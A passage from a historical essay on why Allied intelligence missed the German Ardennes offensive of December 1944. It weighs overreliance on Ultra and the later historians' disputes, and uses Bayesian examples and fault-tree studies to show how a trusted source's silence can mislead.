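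On 12 December the 12th Army Group issued the summary that looks worst in retrospect. Its staff called it "now certain" that attrition was sapping German strength, and described the German defences as thinner and more brittle than they looked on the map. Sibert later told Pogue that nobody had been reading his reports, so he had given the writing to Major Ralph Ingersoll, a well-known journalist, to make them more exciting. Ingersoll's role may explain some of the language, but not the conclusion, which Sibert defended in person two days later.

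Van Doren relates that Strong, Eisenhower's intelligence chief, suggested in an estimate of 7 December that the Germans might try to disrupt the overstretched VIII Corps, and that his superiors told him to brief Bradley in person. When Strong did so on 14 December, Bradley answered that he was aware of the danger and had earmarked divisions to send there if necessary, and ended the discussion with "Let them come!"

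In a 1951 memoir, quoted in ibiblio's chapter, Bradley wrote that no one had warned him of a counter-attack there. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Strong presented the Ardennes as one possibility among several, as other evidence suggests he did. On 10 December Strong's section had reported only "vague rumours" about the Sixth Panzer Army. Shortly after the attack, Air Chief Marshal Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, said that SHAEF's intelligence staff had given no sign that the Germans would use that army soon.

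### Claims of foresight

Most of the intelligence officers who wrote about the battle later claimed to have predicted it in some way, so Barth considers much of their evidence suspect. Dickson is the best-known case. Van Doren repeats MacDonald's story that Dickson exclaimed to Hodges late on 14 December that the attack would come in the Ardennes. His army's written report the next day contains no such forecast, and by then he was leaving for Paris. When Dickson told Pogue after the war that he had expected the attack by the 17th at the latest, Pogue asked where he had been when it came. Dickson also brought charts of the air targets he had identified near the Ardennes, but Pogue noticed nearly as many top-priority targets further north, where no attack had come.

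Eisenhower's report on the campaign, in the Sons of Liberty Museum's excerpt, states that his headquarters had thought an Ardennes counter-attack possible but not highly probable. This may well be accurate, but it is a weak claim because staffs think many things possible. On the morning of 15 December, SHAEF's operations officer told the Allied air commanders that there was nothing to report from VIII Corps.

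In his official history, Pogue therefore judged warnings more simply, by whether they led a commander to move any troops. By that standard the First Army did not expect an attack in the Ardennes. On 13 December it took a combat command, about a third of an armoured division, out of Middleton's reserve and gave it to V Corps for an American attack.

The 4th Division, at the southern end of Middleton's line, did take precautions. Its intelligence officer told the commander, Major General Raymond Barton, about the build-up near Bitburg, and Barton sent him to consult the 12th Army Group in Luxembourg City. The information he brought back persuaded Barton to recall men from the rear rest areas and review his defensive plans with his subordinates. According to an excerpt from Cole published by the U.S. Army, Barton feared a raid on Luxembourg City. The city was not the German objective, but the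 precautions were still useful and took little effort.

### Two reports that went no further

Two later recollections describe signals intelligence units that noticed something and did not pass it on. In the first, Webster says his unit at Bletchley did not tell Hut 3 about the silent network of armoured divisions. When he wrote, he still felt bad about this and thought it had cost lives. He recalled that Calvocoressi had consoled him by saying Hut 3 already suspected an offensive because of increased railway traffic and other signs. Calvocoressi's claim cannot be checked. Ralph Bennett, in a passage quoted by siginthistorian, writes that there is no record of what Hut 3 thought about the evidence at the time, or of whether it had a shared opinion.

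The second recollection comes from Jay Von Werlhof, a traffic analyst in the 114th Signal Radio Intelligence Company, which listened to German radio opposite V Corps. He wrote in a veterans' magazine in 2003 that his platoon had taken bearings on eight German divisions between Monschau and Manderfeld, and three more to the north. The platoon mapped them and wrote a report dated 11 December. By his account, in the passage Van Doren reprints, the lieutenant in charge refused to send the map or the report after comparing them with records from higher headquarters, which showed some of these divisions on the Eastern Front, resting or destroyed, and only four divisions in the whole sector.

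Von Werlhof's account calls for caution. He was writing almost 59 years later, and the German units moving into the area had orders to keep off the air, so bearings on 11 divisions seem like a lot. The company's ordinary daily reports of increased activity also still went to the First Army and SHAEF. If his memory is right, though, the lieutenant rejected new evidence because it contradicted the official list of German divisions, which left the staffs who kept that list with one less reason to correct it.

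### Why so many people accepted the same explanation

Evidence that the Allies trusted Ultra is hard to find in the surviving estimates, because summaries for general circulation could not mention it. The clearest statement comes from Pogue, who in 1980 described the Allies' reasoning as "if an attack was imminent Ultra would have told us". When he interviewed most of the intelligence chiefs in the late 1940s, he did not yet know about the codebreaking and supposed that their secret source was spies. Sibert told Pogue that he had stopped receiving some information. This shows that Sibert knew, at least afterwards, that he had lost something, but not that he had taken the loss as a sign of safety.

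Barth also blames reliance on Ultra, and adds a different misreading from the one Pogue describes. Some people, especially at Bletchley, saw the decline in traffic as evidence of German weakness and a sign that victory was near.

Neither can directly explain what happened at the front. The battalion commander who asked Soya about his nerves did not receive Ultra, and presumably neither did the lieutenant who withheld the map. They could have picked up the confidence of higher headquarters, but they also had simpler reasons to doubt what they heard, such as a quiet sector and a list showing few enemy divisions. Trust in Ultra better explains the calm at army headquarters and above, where officers knew how much they had learned from it in the summer.

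Most Allied officers also believed that Germany was nearly beaten, so they misjudged the scale of the attack more than its likelihood. Nearly every estimate allowed for some German attack, but Brigadier Edgar Williams, Montgomery's chief of intelligence, wrote shortly before the offensive that the enemy "cannot stage a major offensive operation". Eisenhower told Marshall afterwards that the ability of the hastily raised German infantry divisions to attack had astonished everyone.

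The Allies' opinion of Rundstedt misled them about when the Germans would attack. They respected him as a careful professional who would save his tanks until the Allies had crossed the Roer and then counter-attack. Williams, as Pogue remembered his report, wrote that a surprise before Christmas would be likely if Hitler were running the war, but dismissed the idea because he thought Rundstedt was in charge. Williams had judged both men correctly but was wrong about which of them was in charge, and he began his next report with "How wrong I was". Rundstedt had wanted a smaller operation, around Aachen, but Hitler overruled him. Allied staffs had decrypts showing that Hitler personally controlled the refitting of the Sixth Panzer Army, so they had some reason to doubt that Rundstedt would decide how to use it.

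Rivalry between the staffs made such errors harder to correct. Each American intelligence chief answered only to his own commander and could ignore the headquarters above or below. Bradley wrote that he had no time to read the estimates of subordinate units and relied on Sibert and his army commanders to warn him. Dickson's warnings therefore had to reach Bradley partly through Sibert, his rival. Van Doren reports that on 11 December Bedell Smith demanded that Sibert get Dickson "straightened out". Some officers also discounted Dickson because he had previously reported units on the Western Front that were known to be elsewhere. But better relations would not have helped much to predict where the attack would come, since both men expected it in the north.

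The Allies' own plans probably did most to keep their attention on the Roer and the Saar. The First Army was attacking towards the Roer dams, and the Third Army was due to attack along the Saar on 19 December. Bradley's forces had already suffered 64,000 casualties in five weeks of fighting without reaching the Rhine. Van Doren thinks Bradley was also preoccupied with Montgomery, who wanted command of the ground forces and had just won the main role in the next offensive. The quarrel plausibly distracted him, but Van Doren treats it as the principal cause, which seems doubtful because officers who had no part in it made the same mistake.

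Bradley could have strengthened the Ardennes only by weakening an attack elsewhere. He wrote that nothing short of "an unequivocal indication of impending attack" there would have made him give up the winter offensive. Like Pound in 1942, he wanted a certainty that his intelligence could not give. He and Eisenhower had visited Middleton in early November and agreed that the risk was small, because the Germans could not supply a large force over winter roads or reach anything vital. Eisenhower still worried about a "nasty little Kasserine" but left the troops where they were. Both men later called this a calculated risk. Marshall, who had asked about the thin front in October, told Pogue he thought this was hindsight and that they had been surprised.

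### The attack

The Germans attacked early on 16 December, hidden by fog and mist, and drove back five American divisions. More than four hours later the 12th Army Group had still not heard about it. At the 9.15 briefing an operations officer reported no change on VIII Corps' front. Only one front-line report had reached the army group, about heavy traffic in the north of the sector, and an intelligence officer then suggested that the move of a German division might account for it.

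Bradley was with Eisenhower at SHAEF when the news arrived that afternoon. Bedell Smith reminded Bradley that he had been wishing for a counter-attack, and Bradley replied that he had not wanted one this big. Eisenhower and Bradley sent two armoured divisions towards the Ardennes at once. On the 17th SHAEF also ordered forward its only reserve on the Continent, a corps of two airborne divisions refitting at Reims. For the first two days the Allies still thought the Germans might only be trying to disrupt the coming Allied offensives.

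American troops near Monschau and in front of St Vith held out long enough to ruin the German timetable, which called for crossing the Meuse by the end of the second day. By 3 January 1945, according to ibiblio's *Prelude to Victory*, the outcome was no longer in doubt. Pogue puts American casualties at about 70,000 and thinks the battle delayed the end of the war by four to six weeks. HistoryNet gives almost 20,000 Americans killed, another 20,000 captured and 40,000 wounded, with nearly 800 tanks destroyed. Many would have died in an offensive of this size even if the Allies had expected it. Some 7,500 men of the inexperienced 106th Division surrendered, the largest mass surrender of American troops in the war against Germany.

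## The inquests and the historians' dispute

The British began looking for missed warnings while the Ardennes battle was still going on. On 28 December 1944, twelve days after the attack, Sir Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, who was also responsible for Bletchley Park, sent a report to the Director of Military Intelligence at the War Office. The National Archives' catalogue says that *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes* (1944, HW 13/45) covers signs of the offensive in Ultra material, but does not give its conclusions. The archive has not digitised the report, so readers have to order it at Kew or pay for a copy.

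Someone had therefore gone back through the decrypts within a fortnight and found enough signs to report, though the title does not show whether they looked strong or weak. Menzies also had an interest in the answer, because the more signs the report listed, the more the blame would shift from Bletchley to the headquarters that had received the decrypts.

Bletchley's analysts also prepared for a longer study. As GCHQ's historian, siginthistorian had to explain why the archive still held a large collection of message logs in Jaguar, a German air force key, from the period after the Normandy landings. Analysts normally threw such logs away after a few months. They had kept these to study how the German air force's use of radio changed during the retreat, and how the Allies had failed to recognise the preparations for an offensive. If the same pattern appeared in a future war, it might then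 give warning.

Rosengarten's verdict of May 1945, that Ultra had supplied no clue, seems to conflict with Menzies's report. It conflicts less if Rosengarten meant a clue to the place and date, which the decrypts did not give. In the same memorandum, which Van Doren quotes, he explained that Dickson meant his estimate of 10 December as a warning about the Sixth Panzer Army. That army was west of the Rhine, had not yet fought and was free to attack. Ultra had revealed its existence in September.

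### Anzio and Alsace

Ultra had given full warning of at least one major German counter-attack, Kesselring's attempt in February 1944 to destroy the Allied beachhead at Anzio, south of Rome. Hinsley says that decrypts revealed the time, direction and scale of the attack in advance and so saved the beachhead. He treats this as an exception, because Ultra rarely decided the fighting in Italy. But an officer who remembered Anzio had good reason to expect a similar warning the next time.

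On the night of 31 December 1944 the Germans attacked the US Seventh Army in Alsace. Pogue calls this the Colmar attack, after a town further south where the Germans still held ground west of the Rhine. He says that some Ultra was available this time and that the Allies were better prepared than in the Ardennes.

However, the Seventh Army might have prepared just as well without decrypts, because much else had changed in two weeks. After 16 December few officers can have thought the German army incapable of a large attack. The Seventh Army had also stretched its front so that Patton could turn north towards Bastogne, and its commanders knew how exposed they were. Pogue counted a warning only if it led a commander to move troops, but in his single sentence on Alsace he does not identify which decrypts the Seventh Army received before it moved any. The comparison is consistent with his argument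 about the Ardennes but adds little support for it.

### Histories written without Ultra

For almost thirty years after the war, historians could not debate what Ultra had revealed, because Britain and the United States kept its existence secret. Hinsley points out that the standard histories and memoirs of those years already included Ultra's effects without acknowledging them. A reader could learn, for example, that a convoy had changed course, but not that a decrypt was the reason. Deutsch notes that even Sir John Masterman's classified account of Britain's double agents, which he wrote for official use just after the war, could not mention Ultra because many intelligence officers had no clearance for it.

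Pogue ran into this secrecy while writing about the Ardennes for *The Supreme Command*, his 1954 official history of Eisenhower's headquarters. He sent his draft to the intelligence chiefs concerned and received what he later called "almost unbelievable snorts of rage". Sibert, Bradley's former G-2, asked how high Pogue's clearance was. Pogue had held top-secret and cryptographic clearances and had known the plans for the Normandy landings, but Sibert said this was not high enough. Sibert said he would be court-martialed if he explained, but that if he could explain, Pogue would not hold him responsible for the failure.

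About two days later Sibert's wartime deputy, by then deputy head of the CIA, telephoned to confirm that Sibert had lacked certain information and could not discuss it. A week after that Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's former chief of staff and now head of the CIA, telephoned to say that Strong, Eisenhower's G-2, wanted Pogue to know that he had told Smith exactly what would happen and that Smith had paid no attention. Pogue doubted that Smith meant him to accept this in full.

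Pogue could not check what these men told him about the missing source. He answered that its absence did not excuse the intelligence chiefs, who had good information from other sources and had not given it to their commanders. Smith thought the chiefs had tried to outguess the Germans instead of working from what the Germans could do.

Pogue settled with Sibert by agreeing to say nothing worse about the failure than Bradley had said in his memoir. The official judgement on Bradley's staff therefore depended partly on a book in which Bradley was defending himself.

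Pogue referred to the missing source with what he called in 1980 "a careful formula", writing that certain information which had been available earlier ceased to come in during the Ardennes period. Readers in 1954 could not judge how important the loss was. The formula was also too simple, because Ultra decrypts about the German air force and railways had continued. The idea that Ultra had stopped thus entered the history of the battle before historians knew that Ultra existed.

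The first revelations about Ultra did not correct it. Deutsch credits Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, and F. W. Winterbotham, who had organised the Special Liaison Units, with revealing the secret in the early 1970s. According to Neil Webster, quoted by siginthistorian, Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* stated that there had been no evidence of the offensive from Bletchley or anywhere else. Pogue had heard that Sibert was the main source for Anthony Cave Brown's books, which were also among the early works on Ultra, though Sibert had not told him everything. If so, Sibert, one of the officers most open to blame, helped to shape what the public first learned.

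Historians could start checking these accounts when the British government released Hut 3's signals later in the 1970s, but the evidence was still incomplete. Deutsch says that Bletchley had periodically destroyed its weekly charts of German supplies and of what the Germans believed about Allied forces.

### Bradley's charge against his staff

In his second autobiography, *A General's Life* (1983), quoted by Van Doren, Bradley wrote that his intelligence staffs had relied far too heavily on Ultra and neglected other sources. By December, he added, the German army needed radio less because it could use secure landlines. The staffs had apparently not considered that the Germans could prepare an offensive in complete radio and telephone silence.

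Bradley had an obvious interest in this explanation because it moved the blame to his staff and to a source that had supposedly failed them. Van Doren points out that he adopted it only after Ultra became public, and had earlier defended the thin front as a calculated gamble. But Bradley could not have mentioned Ultra in his 1951 memoir, so the change does not show that he made up the new explanation. He died in 1981 and his co-author, Clay Blair, finished the book, so it is harder to tell how much of the passage was Bradley's own view.

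A better reason for doubt is that Bradley attended the Ultra briefing every morning. If his headquarters relied on Ultra too much, he was partly responsible. The same autobiography praises his staff's skill in interpreting the decrypts. It also quotes a 1944 letter in which Marshall called the Japanese ambassador's reports the Allies' main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe. That November, the ambassador reported that Hitler still meant to attack in the west.

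Van Doren accuses Bradley of overlooking that report. He gives the dates the Americans distributed it, but does not show that it reached Bradley. If it did, Bradley had a direct statement of German intentions from one of the sources he valued most.

Van Doren's strongest evidence against Bradley is the annex of 17 November, which Bradley's staff wrote after the attack from the Peel Marshes. Bradley had claimed that the possibility of a hidden build-up did not occur to the staffs, but it clearly had. He also wrote that he knew of nobody in authority who doubted that Rundstedt would fight more or less by the textbook, although his staff had advised against that assumption in the same annex.

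A less conspicuous entry in Van Doren's chronology points the same way. Around 29 November Sibert, the 12th Army Group's G-2, sent his deputy to England "to find out more". The entry does not specify the subject. If it was the coming German operation, which would fit the date, Sibert had noticed that he was missing something, and the lack of news had not simply reassured him.

Bradley was closer to the truth about the landlines than Van Doren allows, though, because the German army in the west used its radios very little that autumn. In reply, Van Doren cites Ralph Bennett's count of more than 11,000 signals from the start of October to the end of January, half of them about the western front.

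That period lasted 123 days, of which 47 came after the offensive began. At an even rate, the commands would have received about 45 western-front signals a day throughout. But if they received 80 a day during the battle, those would account for 3,760 of the 5,500, and the average for the 76 days before it would be only 23. The total fits both cases and does not separate signals about the army from those about the air force, so it does not show that Ultra covered the German army well in November.

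A large number of signals would not disprove overreliance either. A staff that received 45 accurate signals a day had more reason to expect warning of an offensive than a staff whose signals had visibly stopped. If Van Doren is right about the number of signals, Bradley was wrong to say that Ultra had dried up, but he could still have been right that his officers trusted it too much.

Pogue's version of the charge does not depend on Bradley. He argued that the intelligence chiefs had grown used to getting the story from an Ultra representative and no longer analysed other evidence carefully. He based this partly on the contrast between what units had reported before the attack and what the headquarters had predicted. The chiefs could not discuss Ultra when he interviewed them, but by 1980 he had attended conferences in Germany where former Bletchley staff and their German counterparts compared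 notes. His description of the Allies' reasoning is an informed reconstruction rather than a record of what they said in December 1944.

### Bennett's case and its critics

Ralph Bennett held the commanders who read the signals responsible. In *Ultra in the West* (1979), as Van Doren quotes him, he argued that the signals gave "ample grounds for questioning the prevailing view" that the Germans would stay quiet until the next big Allied attack. His argument does not depend on Ultra having named the Ardennes, because he thought the signals were enough to make commanders keep a serious danger in mind.

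Bennett had drafted thousands of the signals in Hut 3, which issued no forecasts and so could not make large mistakes of judgement. He wrote that this immunity made him very cautious about saying that field commanders had more than once misunderstood what Hut 3 sent them.

siginthistorian does not think this caution was enough. Bennett worked only from Hut 3's signals, both in 1944 and when he wrote the book. He had not seen what the commands received from other sources, and he had no experience of weighing several kinds of intelligence together. He had also forgotten how traffic analysis helped the codebreakers. In siginthistorian's view, Bennett wrote a partial account to show that Hut 3 had supplied valuable intelligence and that the commands should have understood it.

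These objections weaken Bennett's judgement of the commanders but not his evidence that the signals existed. A commander deciding whether to strengthen the Ardennes had to weigh the decrypts against prisoners' statements, photographs and the needs of other sectors, and Hut 3's files contain little about these. But if Bennett's quotations are accurate, the claim that Ultra supplied no sign of an offensive is false.

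Hindsight also makes the warnings easier to spot. Assuming an even rate, the commands received about 3,400 signals on the western front between 1 October and 15 December. Van Doren's list of warnings has 29 entries, some covering dozens of repeated requests. Even if they represent 150 signals, that is fewer than one in twenty. An officer in 1944 had to pick them out as they arrived, mixed with everything else. Repetition helped him, since an army group's repeated requests for photographs of the same bridges are easier to notice than one odd message, but his task was still much harder than that of a historian who reads the selected signals one after another.

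siginthistorian has a cause of his own. He wants historians to treat traffic analysis as equal in importance to codebreaking, and he managed the release of the traffic analysts' history. But he does not claim that their evidence would have settled the matter. Had Hinsley seen it, he writes, he would very likely have judged that it was "in the noise".

Deutsch went further, writing in 1978 that Hitler's radio ban "ought in itself to have been ample warning that something unusual was afoot". The analysts who had watched the networks were less certain, even with hindsight. In the extract that siginthistorian reprints, they called the low activity and the ordered silences only "to some extent" an indication that the Germans wanted to hide their plans.

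Hinsley's verdict is milder than Bennett's. In his 1992 lecture he named the Ardennes offensive among the reverses that the Allies "might have avoided" if they had considered Ultra more carefully. siginthistorian similarly summarises his official history as saying that the analysts at the commands should have done better, even though they had limited material from other sources and received some decrypts late. Hinsley had also worked at Bletchley, so he was not neutral, but he and his researchers had studied British intelligence as a whole, not just Hut 3's signals.

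Bradley complained that the staffs relied too heavily on Ultra, and Hinsley that the Allies did not consider it carefully enough. Both can be right, because an officer who expects a plain warning may not try to piece one together from messages about trains and fuel. The historian Antony Beevor makes both complaints in the passage that Shaplin (2019) reposts. He says SHAEF's analysts tended to think Ultra "the fount of all knowledge", and then lists decrypts to which they apparently did not react.

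Other historians explain the surprise in the Ardennes without a theory about Ultra. Carlo D'Este, writing in The History Reader, says that the staffs knew about the Sixth Panzer Army east of Aachen but thought it was positioned there to defend Germany. He makes an exception only for Koch, Patton's G-2. This gives Koch too much credit, since his headquarters had accepted the defensive explanation by 13 December. D'Este also omits the staff of the First Allied Airborne Army, which held no part of the front. According to Van Doren's chronology, that staff identified the Ardennes in its intelligence summaries as the likely place for a German attack.

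### The quarrel with Montgomery

Van Doren argues that Bradley misjudged the Germans because he was absorbed in his contest with Montgomery. Van Doren wrote the paper in 2005 for a conference on military command, to illustrate a Pentagon framework for studying how people share and interpret information. He was therefore looking for personal causes, and he found much evidence of bad relations.

Montgomery wanted one large thrust into Germany from the north, with one man in charge of the ground forces. The offensive that Bradley's armies began on 16 November was supposed to reach the Rhine within about a month but fell well short. On 28 November Montgomery pressed Eisenhower to admit that the plan had failed and to change the command. Eisenhower refused to change the command, but at a conference in Maastricht on 7 December he gave Montgomery the main role in the next offensive and an American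 army to support it. In his second autobiography Bradley recalled thinking that "perhaps my professional future was at stake", and that the compromise left him "distinctly unhappy".

Five days after the conference, Bradley's headquarters issued the summary that described German strength as draining away. Van Doren reads it as an attempt to put the small gains and heavy losses of November in a good light. If the Germans were close to breaking, the offensive had not been a failure and Montgomery had a weaker case. That would help explain why Sibert defended the summary when Strong came to warn Bradley on 14 December. But Van Doren has no document that connects the quarrel to how anyone read a particular report.

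Van Doren relies largely on David Irving's *The War Between the Generals* (1981) for Montgomery's letters and the British reaction to them. Irving's book is a poor source, because an English court found in 2000 that he had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence in his work on Nazi Germany. The quarrel itself is not in doubt, because Bradley described it in his memoirs.

The main problem with the theory is that too many other people made the same mistake, including Montgomery's own intelligence chief. The thin front in the Ardennes also dated from September, before the failed November offensive was planned. When Marshall asked about it in October, the commanders told him that the terrain was too difficult and the German army too weak. In letters to Van Doren in 1985, Pogue reported Marshall's impression that the commanders had not been very interested in German actions that autumn.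 Marshall's impression supports the charge of inattention but does not show that Montgomery caused it.

The dispute over strategy may have affected intelligence through the plan that resulted from it. EUCMH's *American vs. British Intelligence* (2025), a republication of Barth's study, explains that Eisenhower answered Montgomery's demand for one thrust with a plan for two, the second under Patton in the south. He built up his forces in those two areas and kept the Ardennes at minimum strength. Most commanders and staffs knew the plan, so they directed their planning and intelligence collection towards the same two areas. This explanation also applies to officers who had no quarrel with Montgomery, and it fits the shortage of reconnaissance flights over VIII Corps' front better than Bradley's state of mind does.

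### How much overreliance could explain

If trust in Ultra caused the surprise, the headquarters that depended on it most should have done worst. The three American headquarters with the best-documented routines roughly fit this pattern. The 12th Army Group, which corrected other evidence to match the decrypts, issued the most complacent summary. The Third Army kept its order of battle team away from Ultra, and for a time it had the best idea of where the Germans were gathering. At the First Army, Dickson read the signals but kept the Ultra representative at a distance. He predicted a very large offensive but got the location wrong.

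Three headquarters are too few to prove much, and they differed in other ways. Patton was about to attack from a position next to the Ardennes, so his staff had its own reason to watch that flank. The 12th Army Group had also written the best warning about German methods a month earlier.

Armies without a source like Ultra also often failed to see attacks coming. Colonel Walter Nicolai, who ran German military intelligence in the First World War, boasted to Deutsch in 1938 that every German offensive before July 1918 had achieved some surprise. Deutsch allows for exaggeration, but he finds the Second World War very different. He counts only the Ardennes and some of Rommel's offensives in Africa as attacks that surprised the Western Allies once Ultra was established.

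Even without Ultra, the Allies might well have missed the Ardennes offensive and several others. Bradley would still have wanted his divisions for the attacks further north and south. Overreliance on Ultra would better explain why senior staffs made so little of the evidence they had from prisoners, patrols and civilians. Without decrypts, they would have had to depend on those reports to learn what was behind the German front.

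## What can be inferred when a trusted source says nothing

An officer who saw no attack order in the decrypts of December 1944 had some evidence that no attack was coming. The strength of that evidence depended on how often the decrypts would have lacked such an order just before a real attack. It was strong if Ultra nearly always gave warning, but weak if the Germans could keep a large attack out of their radio messages.

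Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, made it routine for CIA analysts to ask, before writing that there is no evidence for something, "If this hypothesis is true, can I realistically expect to see evidence of it?" His example is the Indian nuclear tests of 1998. American intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer objects that they treated an unproven hypothesis as if they had disproved it. He argues that they should have listed the possibilities, including that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and then asked how well they could see through such concealment.

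In December 1944 Allied intelligence staffs could have considered two kinds of German attack, one organised by radio and one organised by courier and cable. The lack of orders in the decrypts was strong evidence against the first but almost no evidence against the second. A staff that asked only whether an attack was coming would have missed this difference. The absence of a message can be much more informative when the message could only have been sent by radio, as with the German warning to U-boats that Denning looked for during convoy PQ 17.

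An officer can also make the opposite mistake and treat silence as evidence of an attack. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, said in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was itself ominous. An essay on Read the Sequences argues that although a secret organisation might well delay its sabotage, a lack of sabotage is still more likely if no such organisation exists. Likewise, when a source that sometimes detects attacks gives no warning, an attack should seem less likely, if only slightly. An officer needs other evidence to become more worried, such as signs that the enemy has ordered radio silence.

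### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives the size of these changes. Writing P(A | B) for the chance of A given B:

P(attack | no warning) = P(no warning | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(no warning | attack) × P(attack) + P(no warning | no attack) × P(no attack)]

In an invented example, an enemy is about to attack in 100 of 1,000 weeks, so the prior chance of attack is 10 per cent. A source never raises a false alarm, so it gives no warning in the 900 quiet weeks. If it catches 90 per cent of attacks, it misses 10, and an attack follows 10 of the 910 weeks without a warning, or 1.1 per cent. If it catches 20 per cent, it misses 80, and an attack follows 80 of the 980 weeks without a warning, or 8.2 per cent.

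Every warning is true in both versions, so the source's accuracy would not tell an officer which figure applied.

An ordered radio silence is evidence that an attack may be coming. If 100 of 1,000 weeks precede an attack, and traffic analysts observe a radio silence in 80 per cent of those weeks and 20 per cent of the others, they will observe 80 silences before attacks and 180 at other times. Observing one therefore raises the chance of attack from 10 per cent to 80 in 260, or 31 per cent. The chance is still below half because armies also order radio silence for ordinary moves.

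A prisoner then says that an attack is coming. Prisoners say this in 40 per cent of the weeks before an attack and 10 per cent of other weeks, independently of what the other source reports.

| What the officer knew before | Chance of attack | Chance after the prisoner's report |
|---|---|---|
| No warning from a source he thinks catches 90% of attacks | 1.1% | 4% |
| No warning from a source that really catches 20% | 8.2% | 26% |
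| An ordered radio silence | 31% | 64% |

Suppose a commander would move his reserve if the chance of attack were at least one in four. Given the same prisoner and the same decrypts, he would leave it where it was if he believed the 90 per cent figure, but move it if he knew the true figure.

Nobody knows the right figures for December 1944. The example also covers only the lack of an explicit warning, but Ultra supplied other evidence, such as requests for photographs of the Meuse crossings, which should have raised the estimate again.

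### Why a good record stops applying

In the summer of 1944, many German landlines were cut and the Germans had to organise attacks by radio. Ultra's record from that period therefore showed how often Bletchley could detect attacks organised by radio, but not how often it could detect those organised by other means.

The enemy also chooses which attacks to hide, and will usually try hardest to hide those that matter most to him. A source may therefore detect most small attacks and miss the largest. If an officer thinks the enemy would keep three out of four large attacks entirely off the radio, and the source would catch 90 per cent of the rest, he should expect it to catch 22.5 per cent of large attacks. With the same 10 per cent prior, a lack of warning would leave a 7.9 per cent chance of attack, even if he trusted every decrypt.

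A source's record will not show that the enemy has changed his methods until a hidden attack takes place. Until then, every week in which the source reports no attack and none occurs looks like another success. Any earlier sign of the change has to come from other evidence, such as a fall in army radio traffic while the air force transmits as before.

An officer who overrates a source's coverage will also underrate reports from other sources. In the example, if he starts from a 1.1 per cent chance of attack, he needs four independent prisoners' reports of the same strength to raise it above half. If he starts from 8.2 per cent, he needs only two. Real prisoners' reports are often not independent. If several men heard the same speech from the same officer, the others' reports may add little to the first.

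He may also count the missing warning twice. It has already reduced his estimate from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. If he then decides that the prisoner must be unreliable because Ultra mentioned no attack, and gives the report half its proper weight, his estimate rises to about 2 per cent instead of 4. Over several months he may come to think prisoners are a poor source in general, partly just because Ultra did not confirm what they said.

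### Why people overlook what is missing

An experiment suggests that people make too little allowance for missing information even when they know that some is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, to show why a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

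The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and to estimate how many delays each branch would account for. Some students saw the full tree. Others saw a version without three of the named branches, and the instructions warned them that the categories shown probably did not cover everything. If these students had allowed fully for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report these average shares for "all other problems":

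| Participants | Branches removed | Share with the full tree | Share expected without those branches | Share actually given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26 per cent of failures, and those who saw the first shortened tree blamed it for 43 per cent. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars would fail to start less often. That result is closer to what happened in 1944, because leaving out some dangers made the total danger look smaller.

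Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people, whereas Heuer says the effect was much greater among non-mechanics. Heuer's account fits the figures better, because when the same three branches were missing, mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems" and students moved only 16 per cent. Experience therefore seems to have helped, but the mechanics still left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for. Their exact figure is uncertain because their two groups had only 13 and 16 people.

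Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations: availability (people may not think of causes they cannot see), ambiguity (they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to) and credibility (they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important). Credibility is the closest to the trust that Allied staffs are supposed to have placed in Ultra.

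The students and mechanics also had an easier task than an intelligence staff. The machine was familiar, and the page had a line for whatever the tree left out, while the signals sent to a headquarters came with no such line. Heuer recommends that analysts list the relevant things they have no information about, lower their confidence to match, and ask whether the gap is normal or a sign of unusual activity. Allied staffs would have needed Bletchley's help to make such a list.

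### Warnings that are present but have no effect

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the best-known study of surprise attack, deals mainly with evidence that officials did receive. The United States was reading Japanese diplomatic messages before the attack on Hawaii in December 1941. Wohlstetter argued that officials missed the useful signs ("signals") among much irrelevant or misleading information ("noise"). Her explanation fits the decrypts that Allied staffs received and explained away in 1944, but not the messages that Bletchley never read, since more careful sorting could not have found them.

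American traffic analysts also misread radio silence before Pearl Harbor. As historians usually tell it, they lost track of the Japanese aircraft carriers in the weeks before the attack and assumed the carriers were in home waters, where they had been during earlier silences. But carriers crossing the Pacific to attack would have been just as quiet as carriers in port, so the silence was almost no evidence of where they were.

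In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) doubts that better methods of analysis can prevent such failures. He blames the major ones more on the psychology of leaders than on analysts who missed relevant data. Authorities, he writes, "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He thinks remedies such as assuming the worst, or appointing someone to argue the opposite case, either demand too much of a leader's time or create new problems while solving old ones.

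A serious objection to telling commanders to distrust silence is that they would have to defend every sector at once if they treated every lack of warning as possible cover for an attack. Bradley could not have defended every sector and also attacked towards the Rhine. But an 8 per cent chance of attack can justify small precautions even if it cannot justify cancelling an offensive. A staff could send more reconnaissance flights over a quiet sector, or ask Bletchley what it had been unable to read.

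### The Israeli listening devices in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Most of the Israeli army were reservists, who took time to call up. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), Israel's leaders were sure they would have at least 48 hours' warning. Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The "Special Means of Collection"*, argues that they did not call up the reserves in time because they were mistaken about whether a secret surveillance system was working.

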